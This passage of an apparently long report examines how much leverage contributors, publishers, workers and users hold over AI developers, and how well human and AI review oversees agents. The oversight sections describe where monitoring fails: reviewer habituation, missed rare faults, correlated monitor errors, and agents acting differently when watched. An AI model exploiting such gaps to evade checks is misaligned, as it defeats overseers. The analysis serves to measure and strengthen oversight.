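Contributors whose work a developer needs must also be able to stop together and to afford stopping. And they have to hold out until the developer feels the loss, before it finds substitutes. While they hold out for a time $T$, the developer loses roughly

$$\text{loss} = V\int_0^T D(t)\,dt,$$

where $V$ is the yearly value of the product's advantage over the baseline and $D(t)$ is dependence at time $t$, after any substitutes found by then.

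Suppose $V$ is $1 billion. The chatbot in the worked example lost 14% of its advantage as soon as all new writing stopped, so a month without new writing would cost the developer about $12 million. For paid training data, dependence starts at zero and might rise to 5% over a year. A month's stoppage would then cost the developer only about $170,000 during that month, although later models might be worse because of the missing work. The experts would lose a month's pay immediately.

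Both figures assume that everybody stops. If only some contributors do, the others can often supply much the same thing.

| Group | Does the system need them? | Can they stop together? | What would it cost them? | How soon could the developer replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Yes, for recent facts | With difficulty, since they compete | Visitors from search | At once, if other sites carry the story |
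| Paid experts | Yes, for harder tasks in later models | Rarely, since most work alone | Their pay | Quickly for common skills, slowly for rare ones |
| Users | To some extent | Hardly, given their numbers | Little, if a rival product is as good | At once, from users who stay |
| Developers' own staff | Yes | Fairly easily | Salary and shares, unless a rival hires them | Slowly |

### Data strikes and help for a rival

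Vincent and four colleagues described three forms of data leverage in 2020. In a data strike, people withhold new data or delete old data. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer. In data poisoning, which can be unlawful, they supply misleading data to make a company's system worse.

Deleting old data does little by itself, because a trained model keeps what it has learned. Strikers need a law that forces the company to delete or retrain the model as well. The US Federal Trade Commission set a precedent when it made a company delete both its customers' photos and the face-recognition models it had trained on them.

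#### What a strike does

In his dissertation, Vincent simulated strikes against a program that recommends films. He took 1 million ratings from about 6,000 people, removed those of a random group and retrained the program. He then checked how many of the films each person had liked appeared at the top of their recommendations. The strikers kept using the service, but the program gave them the same general recommendations as anyone whose ratings it didn't have.

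A strike by 30% of users removed about half of the benefit of personal recommendations, and a strike by 37.5% set the program back to the level of a method from 1999. Strikes had less effect on larger datasets. With 20 million ratings, a 30% strike removed only 37% of the benefit, even though it involved about 41,400 people, compared with 1,800 in the smaller dataset.

The effect looks much smaller in the raw scores. The 30% strike on the smaller dataset reduced the share of liked films that the program found from 77.4% to 76.7%. The drop was small because personalising the list had added only about 1.4 points. Vincent argues that differences this small can be worth a great deal to a company such as Netflix. But some of the loss fell on the strikers, who got worse recommendations.

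A boycott, in which the same share of users left the service completely, did far more damage. The figure fell to 53.9%, mostly because the program no longer found any films for the people who had left. So the users' business was worth much more to the company than their data.

Strikes also affect some users more than others. When half of the horror fans withdrew their ratings, accuracy fell over six times as much for the remaining horror fans as for everybody else. A small group with unusual tastes or knowledge can therefore seriously harm one part of a service while barely affecting its average performance.

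#### Why a rival gains more than the target loses

Let $f(p)$ be a model's performance when it trains on a share $p$ of the data. If a share $p$ of users go on strike, the company's performance falls by $f(1) - f(1-p)$. If they give the same data to a rival that has none, the rival's performance rises by $f(p) - f(0)$. The rival's gain is usually larger, because the first batch of data helps most. For example, if performance grew with the square root of the amount of data, 20% of users could either lower the company's performance by 11% or bring a rival up to 45% of the company's original performance.

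In Vincent's simulations of four tasks, 5% of users could raise a new rival's performance halfway from the baseline to the larger company's by giving the rival their data, and 10–20% could raise it four-fifths of the way. When 30% of users also deleted their data from the larger company, the deletion closed at most another 5% of the gap.

Giving data to a rival creates bargaining power only if the rival can build a competitive product. In the simulations, film fans who hadn't given the rival their own ratings got no personal recommendations from it. None of the simulations involved a large language model. A new company that received 20% of ChatGPT's conversations would still need chips and pretraining.

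#### Scarce expertise

In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026), Vincent concedes that larger training sets have reduced the effect any one person can have on a model's general abilities. But developers now sell the same model for many kinds of work, and in some of these only a handful of people can produce good data or tell whether an answer is right. Vincent thinks these people could have a lot of leverage, especially if they withhold the data that developers use to evaluate models.

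This fits the finding by Skalnes and colleagues that physicians' criteria catch faults that model-written criteria miss. Suppose only ten engineers can judge a plan for repairing an old type of dam. Without them, a developer could still produce a model that writes such plans but would have trouble showing a buyer that the plans are safe. The engineers could also agree on terms far more easily than ten million users could.

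Specialists may not keep their bargaining power for long, because the developer can reuse their criteria once they have written them. They therefore need to negotiate before they hand over the work. Evaluation gives them a somewhat stronger position than training data does, because a test becomes less useful once models have trained on it or learned to pass it, and the developer has to come back for another. This leverage helps a few specialists but does little for the many people whose knowledge is common.

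### Publishers and search traffic

#### Cloudflare's default

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers has little effect if its competitors let them in. Cloudflare, which sits between visitors and more than 20% of web domains, can change this by blocking crawlers by default for new customers, so that many sites block them without having to coordinate.

*Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, 1 July 2026) announced that from 15 September, Cloudflare would by default block crawlers that collect training data, and those that fetch pages for agents acting on a user's behalf, from pages with ads on all new domains. Crawlers that only build a search index would still be allowed. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, and Cloudflare said it would block those too on any site that had chosen to refuse training.

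That would have seriously threatened Google, but also the sites, which could have disappeared from its search results. Cloudflare softened the plan before the date arrived. By August, according to Lee in *Say it once*, new customers who said they earned money from ads would start with a setting that disallows training, and other new customers would start with no blocks.

The version of Cloudflare's setting that took effect on 15 September treats AI companies differently depending on whether they also run a search engine. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, explains that it blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Google, Apple and Microsoft crawlers can still collect pages for search, and a line in the site's robots.txt file tells these companies not to train on those pages. Microsoft does not plan to follow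 that instruction until early 2027. A site can still block these three companies' crawlers as well, but it then gives up its place in their search results.

About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training, while fewer than 1% refuse search, which shows how much sites value their place in search results. Publishers can block OpenAI's training crawler without losing readers, because it sends them none, but many would lose more than they could hope to gain by blocking Google's crawler.

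The three search companies accepted some conditions. To keep their access to sites that refuse training, they have to respect the refusal, let sites opt out of AI summaries, show which pages were available for training, and demonstrate that a refusal doesn't lower a site's search ranking. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents these conditions as a model shared with the three companies. The threatened block may have helped persuade the companies to accept them, but Google already faced similar demands from the British regulator.

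*Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer, but publishers are not guaranteed any money. The amount AI companies will pay depends on how much they would lose without the content. The data compliance gap that Fan and colleagues measured suggests that models trained without the sites that have opted out so far would lose little general ability. Publishers probably have a stronger case for payment when a chatbot uses their recent articles to answer a question.

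#### The British rules

On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search, such as the AI Overviews that appear above ordinary results. Publishers can also refuse to let Google use their content for fine-tuning, a later stage of training. Google has nine months to comply fully. The CMA said the order would put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate with Google.

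Without further protection, Google could have strongly deterred publishers from opting out by ranking those that did lower in the ordinary results. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* forbids this. Google also has to credit publishers clearly and, under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), give them detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features.

Sites that opt out still lose potential visitors. InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026) reports that they get none from Google's AI features. More than 2.5 billion people a month use one of these features, AI Overviews.

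Whether opting out is worth the lost traffic depends on what other publishers do. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same court case, and each gets 5,000 visits a month from links in Google's AI answers. If one opts out, Google can still write the answer from the other nine. That paper loses its 5,000 visits, and readers who are satisfied with the AI answer still don't click on its ordinary link. If all ten opt out, Google has little to summarise, and readers who want to know about the case have to open an article. Each paper would like the others to opt out but has a reason to stay in.

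The British order does nothing to solve this. An agreement between competing publishers to withhold their articles could break competition law unless lawmakers make an exception. Australia's 2021 law on payments for news makes one by letting publishers bargain together.

Some publishers wanted to see figures on clicks from Google's AI features, which Google had to provide by 3 December, before they changed anything (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). That is sensible, since without the figures they can't tell how much they would lose by opting out. Other publishers may be unable to opt out, because new deals with Google prevent them from opting out of AI indexing (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). Publishers who sign such deals get some benefit now, but give up the threat of opting out, which could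 get them better terms later.

### Paid experts and employees

#### Contractors who are needed but replaceable

Many people who produce expert training data are in a weak position, even though demand for it has grown quickly. In *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, Bansal (2025) reported for Wired on contractors who assessed and rewrote answers by Google's Gemini, many of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. The outsourcing company GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 of them without warning in 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some workers believed this was punishment for protesting. Documents seen by Wired also suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system that could replace them.

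Google still needed people to judge answers, but not those 200 in particular. Growing demand for human input didn't protect workers at Elon Musk's company xAI. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had dismissed about 500 workers, mostly generalists, who trained its Grok chatbot, while it planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold.

Contractors' working conditions make it hard for them to bargain. They work from home and may have signed agreements not to discuss the project, so they can't easily find out who else is working on it, let alone agree to stop. The company that hires them can end a project overnight because it has promised them no hours, and it has other applicants waiting. A developer that buys from several data companies can also turn to the others if the contractors at one refuse to work.

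The delay before anyone notices a stoppage further weakens people's bargaining power. Passengers notice the same morning that a bus driver stops work, but nobody notices that a lawyer has stopped writing criteria until the next model. By then the developer may have found another lawyer, bought a simulated law office or reused old criteria.

Contractors could improve their bargaining position through a minimum notice period, a union that covers workers at different data companies, or payment each time a developer reuses a set of criteria. These measures would make it easier for contractors to refuse work, or harder to replace those who do, without making the models more dependent on their work.

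#### Staff who can leave together

The developers' own employees have had the clearest success. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had said it had jobs for them. Altman returned within five days.

All the conditions in the table were met. OpenAI couldn't operate without nearly its whole staff, and the employees worked together and could organise within days. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could afford to leave, and nobody could have hired 700 replacements in a week.

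The case is only partly about continuing human input, because much of what these employees did, such as designing training runs, falls outside the four channels. It does show that people who can stop an AI company won't necessarily use that power on behalf of the public. OpenAI's employees wanted their chief executive back, many also had valuable shares to protect, and users had no part in the decision.

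### Users and payment for data

Users can switch chatbots more easily than they can leave a social network, where their friends are. A conversation is mostly text, so they can export it and continue elsewhere. Vincent's 2026 guide recommends trying several products to keep switching easy, and turning off the setting that lets a company train on one's chats. For most people, turning off that setting is the easiest form of data strike because they can keep using the product.

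Even small inconveniences can weaken a boycott. *Out of Site* (2019) tested a browser tool that helped people avoid the websites of companies they were boycotting. Its 42 participants came from communities that already supported a boycott, but some made an exception for companies such as Amazon or found ways around the tool.

A campaign called QuitGPT, which urged people to leave ChatGPT, claimed 1.5 million participants in 2026. ChatGPT already had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so the campaign involved at most about 0.3% of users, compared with 30% in Vincent's simulated strike. That was far too few people to make ChatGPT noticeably worse by withholding their data. The campaign may have mattered more by generating publicity or sending customers to rivals, since use of Anthropic's Claude appeared to surge at about the same time.

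People who turn off a data-sharing setting make no demand, so the company has nothing to agree to. Someone has to state the terms on which they would share their data again. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed "data unions" for this purpose in *Radical Markets* (2018). A data union would negotiate with technology companies for its members and could ask all its members to withhold their data at once. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues, 2018) makes the underlying argument that data is the product of people's work and companies should pay for it.

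#### Why the payments might be small

A common objection is that there isn't enough money to make much difference to each person. At its early 2026 rate, Mercor pays its contractors about $820 million a year. Split equally among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, that would be $1.64 each a year.

Larger payments would need a different source of money. In his dissertation, Vincent simulated data dividends averaging $2,000 a person. Paying that to about 260 million American adults would cost $520 billion a year, more than 600 times what Mercor pays its contractors.

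Supporters can reply that today's prices are low because people don't bargain together. Suppose a million users' corrections add $100 million to a product's value, but the developer would lose only $1 if any one user left, since others report the same mistakes. A user negotiating alone could get at most $1, while a union of all the users could ask for up to $100 each. Similarly, removing one book from a training set matters much less than removing all the books.

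The reply is right about the method of pricing, but it doesn't support the larger hopes for data as labour. Even $100 a year isn't a living, and users would get it only if they could stop together. They may do better to ask for things that don't shrink when many people share them. A payment of $100 million split among 100 million people is only $1 each, but a promise that the company won't use their conversations for surveillance would benefit each of them in full.

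### If institutions need people less

AI's dependence on human input can rise while the economy's need for human labour falls, or the reverse. Suppose 10,000 physicians keep writing criteria for a medical model that does the work of a million doctors. The model depends heavily on human input, but most doctors have lost their jobs. Or suppose a model needs no new human data but can't fit a boiler or bathe a patient. The economy would still need plumbers and nurses. The value of $D$ for an AI product therefore doesn't measure whether the economy still needs people's labour or whether their jobs are safe.

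Two works from 2025 argue that people in general could lose power if AI takes over most labour. One is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues.

1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because people control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so because they can't function without people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
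2. As AI becomes better or cheaper at these roles, competition pushes institutions to use it. A company that keeps its human staff may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind other countries.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to keep them healthy, educated or content. People also have less to withhold, because a strike by workers whom an employer no longer needs does no harm.
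4. The direct forms of control weaken too. People without wages have less to spend, and companies that earn most of the income can spend more on influencing laws and public opinion.
5. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has a reason not to restrain them. In the end, people might be unable to regain control.

Every step of this process can result from ordinary decisions to save money or keep up with a competitor, even if nobody plans it and no AI system seeks power.

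In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine focus on the incentives of powerful people and institutions. A government that relies on taxes from workers gains when those workers are skilled and productive, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals. If its revenue comes from AI instead, that reason disappears. Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse governments because their rulers can live on the revenue without needing the population.

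The premise about taxes is sound. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from income taxes and social security contributions, mostly paid out of wages. Step 2 is less certain, because there may still be a lot of work that people want other people to do. Step 3 doesn't necessarily follow either. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Retired people vote in large numbers, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old. So institutions can serve people whose labour they don't need, at least while most other people still work and pay tax.

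#### What oil states show

Some evidence supports the comparison with oil, but researchers disagree about what it shows. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences.

Comparing countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no sign that a country became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. Many oil-rich dictatorships had been undemocratic before anyone found oil there.

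Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the long period hides a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Many governments then took over the industry and received the money themselves, and after that oil did seem to help dictatorships survive. If they are right, oil's effect on a dictatorship's survival depends on who gets the revenue.

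Norway supports a similar reading. It had been a democracy for decades when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and its voters and courts could control what the government did with the money. Overall, the evidence better supports the claim that easy revenue helps whoever already holds power than the claim that it turns democracies into dictatorships. If that is right, AI revenue would be most dangerous in countries where rulers already face few limits.

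AI also differs from oil in ways that could make its effects weaker or stronger than oil's. Oil money often goes straight to a government, while private companies earn most AI revenue and a government has to tax them to get a share. That leaves more room for conflict between the rich and the rulers, which can protect other people. But a government with oil still needs police officers, soldiers and clerks, who can refuse to cooperate. A government with sufficiently capable AI might not need them, which would also remove a check on how it uses that AI. No oil state has been able to do without people to that extent, so the effects can't be observed in any of them.

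#### Power that doesn't come from being needed

People also have power through votes, law, ownership and what they buy. For example, the British order to Google gave publishers a legal right to opt out without their having to stage a boycott first, and small local papers got the same right as national ones.

People don't need a job to vote, and a majority can tax AI companies whether or not those companies need its labour. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would remain as effective if governments no longer needed citizens' cooperation and most campaign money came from the owners of AI. How worrying this is depends on the country. People would have time to notice the change and respond to it where elections are free and courts are independent. Losing the power to strike could matter a great deal, though, in countries whose rulers tolerate elections mainly because they fear strikes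 or mass unrest.

Owning shares in AI companies could replace some of the income people lose from work. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. A similar fund could hold the AI shares. Its payments wouldn't depend on how useful anybody's data was, which avoids the main weakness of paying people for data. But a fund protects people only if the government can't easily spend the money on something else, so it depends on votes and law too.

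Consumer choice is the weakest of the four, because it depends on having money to spend. People who lose their wages and have no other income can't put pressure on a company by buying from its competitor. Companies that sell to the public would still need customers with incomes, so some might support a dividend. Companies that sell mostly to governments or other companies would not have that incentive.

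People who want shares in AI companies, stronger courts or a tax on AI revenue can therefore press for them much more effectively while a general strike would still stop the trains and leave the tax office without staff.

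## What less human input means for human oversight

People who work on an AI system sometimes catch its faults, so a developer that needs less of their work may also end up with fewer people checking the system. But improving how well a system does its tasks is different from checking it, which gives someone a chance to notice a fault and then correct it, block it or shut the system down.

| | Checks the system | Doesn't check it |
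|---|---|---|
| Contributes much | An engineer who plans a job for coding agents and reads what they produce | A physician who writes grading criteria for a medical chatbot and never sees the finished product |
| Contributes little or nothing | An auditor who supplies no data or direction but can have the system shut down | A clerk who approves every action without reading it |

The formula for dependence does not measure the auditor's contribution. If she left, the system would complete at least as many tasks as before, so $D$ would be zero or negative. To measure what she adds, an evaluator needs to know what share of harmful actions she stops.

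In the physician's case, by contrast, the chatbot may depend heavily on her criteria, but she won't know if it starts recommending dangerous doses next year. A high value of $D$ therefore isn't evidence that anyone is overseeing the system.

### What checking each channel provides

Automating a channel can leave a system's performance unchanged and still remove a check.

When people are paid to label a model's answers, the labels reflect human standards. For example, a contractor who ranks two answers about debt has to decide whether it is worse to be blunt or vague. When a model does the ranking, its rankings reflect standards from its own training, and nobody has to read the answers. This can remove a human check, though it was always a weak one because labellers couldn't stop a release.

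Users' corrections reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. The number of corrections falls when a system improves, but it also falls when people stop looking at the work. Suppose a company's staff read every invoice that an AI system prepares and find 50 mistakes a month. If the system starts paying invoices directly, the company might hear about only five mistakes a month, even though the system makes just as many as before.

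A person who must approve an action can block it before it does harm, which labels and complaints can't do. If software gives the approval instead, it blocks only the actions it recognises as dangerous.

Fresh human-written content lets people check an AI system against an outside source. For example, a reporter who attended a town council meeting can show that a chatbot is wrong about a library closure. A page generated from the chatbot's answer looks like a second source but provides no independent check. If reporters stopped covering the council, the chatbot would make more mistakes about it, and residents would find them harder to notice.

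### Whether a human in the loop protects anyone

Many safety rules rely on a "human in the loop", a person who must review or approve what a system does. The main worry is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers can measure how much protection reviewers provide by planting faults and counting how many they catch.

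#### Programmers checking an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The programmers knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the study had results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

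In 65 of the 71 cases, programmers made some check beyond the required test, but often one that couldn't have exposed the defect. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its code, wouldn't necessarily have shown this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, programmers produced evidence that exposed the defect but still didn't recognise it.

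The catch rate in everyday work could be higher or lower than 39%. Programmers have more reason to be careful with their own projects, but they also expect fewer faults than in this study, where four of the six tasks began with faulty code. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%. Their alertness may not have lasted. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference is weak evidence.

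#### Approving commands one at a time

People did much worse at approving single commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent and approved its commands. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

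The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was testing a feature that replaces this kind of approval. Both are reasons to suspect the figure is too low. But even if developers were three times as careful with their own code, they would still approve more than half of such commands. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, but most requests are harmless, so that rate by itself shows little.

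Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise.

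Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure the code's quality. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to plant the same faults early and late in a reviewer's experience.

#### Doctors and wrong advice

Results from medical trials are more mixed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice.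 If the whole difference came from the three cases with bad advice, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't remove the problem. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

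*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found little harm from wrong AI predictions in a trial with pathologists. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the trial recorded only 12 in which a pathologist made an error by adopting a wrong prediction. That suggests the pathologists resisted about nine in ten of the wrong predictions.

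Automation bias also seems weaker when people have a reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, while many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

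A human in the loop can protect people, but the amount of protection varies too much to take for granted. Protection is probably greatest when an expert can examine the evidence directly, as a pathologist can with a slide, and least when someone has to approve a long series of mostly harmless commands.

#### Making reviewers better

To make human oversight more effective, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, asking them to give reasons whether they agree or disagree, and limiting their workload. Recording a judgment first reduces overreliance, but people trust and like such designs less, according to research cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026). If a company lets its staff choose, they may therefore pick a less protective design.

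Reviewers also need skills that they may lose if they only review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare and difficult cases, where their judgment matters most. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Advanced programmers presumably became skilled by writing a lot of code, and people who have always left that to agents may never reach the same level.

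### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit assessment. As far as the risks and circumstances require, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its decisions, and bring it to a safe halt.

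When a system identifies someone at a distance by their face or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Some systems that reach the market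 before those dates also have a grace period.

A general coding agent probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act, so Article 14 may never cover the kind of approvals that Anthropic tested. Even where it applies, it doesn't set a minimum share of faults that overseers must catch. A company could install a stop button and train its staff, and they might still miss most of the dangerous actions. To know whether the oversight works, regulators will need to measure how many of those actions staff catch.

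### What an audit of 300 actions can show

An auditor doesn't have to examine everything an agent does. Suppose she picks 300 actions at random from a complete log and finds no fault. If a share $p$ of all actions were faulty, the chance that a sample of 300 contained none would be $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the highest plausible fault rate, she sets this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

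She can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. For any sample of $n$ actions with no faults, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$.

The calculation assumes she recognises every fault she examines. If she notices only a share $d$ of them, it limits $dp$ instead of $p$, so the bound on $p$ becomes about $3/(nd)$. The table shows the effect of lower detection rates, two of which come from the experiments on programmers and testers.

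| Share of faults noticed | Where the figure comes from | Highest plausible fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | A perfect reviewer | 1.0% |
| 50% | Assumed | 2.0% |
| 39% | Programmers with hidden defects | 2.5% |
| 13.6% | Testers approving commands | 7.3% |
| 5% | The same testers after 50 or more requests | 20% |

An auditor with time to think should do better than someone clicking through requests, but she needs to measure her detection rate, $d$, rather than assume it. For example, a colleague could mix 40 known faults into the sample. If the auditor finds 20, $d$ is about 50%, give or take roughly 15 points, which puts the bound between about 1.5% and 2.8%. Real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones, which would make the bound too low.

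#### Why a small human share can be enough

The bound that a random sample puts on an agent's fault rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how much the agent does. If the agent takes a million actions a month, one person can review 300 of them, or 0.03%, in ten hours at two minutes each. A fault that affects 5% of actions would almost certainly appear in that sample. A reviewer with only a 50% chance of noticing each instance would miss all of them about one time in 2,000. For common faults, human involvement can therefore shrink a great deal without leaving the agent unsupervised.

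#### Where sampling fails

Small samples usually miss rare faults. In a system that takes a million actions a month, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 actions would happen about ten times a month, but a sample of 300 actions would have only a 0.3% chance of including one. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 actions and find no faults, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes per action. If she noticed only half of the faults, she would need to check twice as many actions.

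Rare faults might not matter much if each one only misspells a file name, but ten a month is a disaster if each one deletes a customer's database. An audit at the end of the month can't bring the data back, so actions that nobody can undo need a check beforehand or limits on the agent's permissions.

Every reviewer might miss a security hole in code that otherwise looks well written. The chance $d$ that a reviewer catches the fault is then zero, and finding no faults in a sample of three million actions is no better evidence than finding none in a sample of 300. The auditor needs another kind of evidence, such as an attempt to break into the finished program or a record of what later went wrong. Sampling also fails if the agent behaves differently when someone is likely to review its work.

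A company that keeps only enough reviewers for when its software is working well may also have too few when the software gets worse. Wang and Rachev's mathematical model includes periods when the software becomes less reliable, for example because the cases have changed. Suppose ten reviewers can handle 250 cases a day, and the software normally sends them 200 out of 10,000. If the cases change and 500 now need a person, the queue grows by 250 a day. Wang and Rachev show that beyond a certain point, no rule for choosing which cases to send can both maintain safety and keep the queue under control.

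### Using AI to review AI

A model can read every one of a million actions, which no affordable human team could do. In Anthropic's test, human testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, while an automatic check that blocks risky commands stopped 89% of them. The check worked equally well however long the session lasted.

The testers would have added little to the automatic check. The software blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and people refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused about 15% of the commands that the software blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the software missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise, so the human check provided less backup than would be expected from its average catch rate.

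This is good evidence for replacing routine approvals with an automatic check, at least for commands like these, but weaker evidence for removing people altogether. According to the same announcement, the check still missed 7% of the attacks after the safety company Apollo Research had attacked it and Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

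AI reviewers may also share the faults of the model they review. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model was a worse judge of faults it couldn't fix without help. Suppose two AI checks review an agent's work, and each misses 11% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1.2%. If the second is a copy of the first and tends to miss the same actions, both may still miss nearly 11%. Adding a model from another developer helps only if it makes different mistakes, so an evaluator should report how often both checks miss the same fault.

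Giving the AI's verdict to a person doesn't necessarily solve this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help human judges who can see the output of an AI that is usually but not always right. People may do more good by checking the AI reviewer itself. The UK AI Security Institute did this with an AI monitor that looked for cheating by other models. Its staff tested the monitor on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds. This takes far fewer hours than reading every log, but it needs people who can recognise cheating without the monitor's help.

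The most advanced models are also becoming harder to oversee, according to AISI tests reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Some oversight doesn't depend on the developer needing the overseers' work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from the nonprofit METR about as much access as employees have. The team's job is to assess the risks of Anthropic's models and practices and publish what it finds. Its members don't write training data or direct Claude, and Claude would perform no worse if they left. Anthropic says such evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

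The written terms are fairly strong. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can require them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customers' data and details of how its models work, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

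Evaluators inside a company could make some measurements that outsiders can't. With access to complete logs, they could draw a random sample of an agent's actions, plant known faults to see how many the company's reviewers catch, and check its AI monitors against cases that people have examined by hand.

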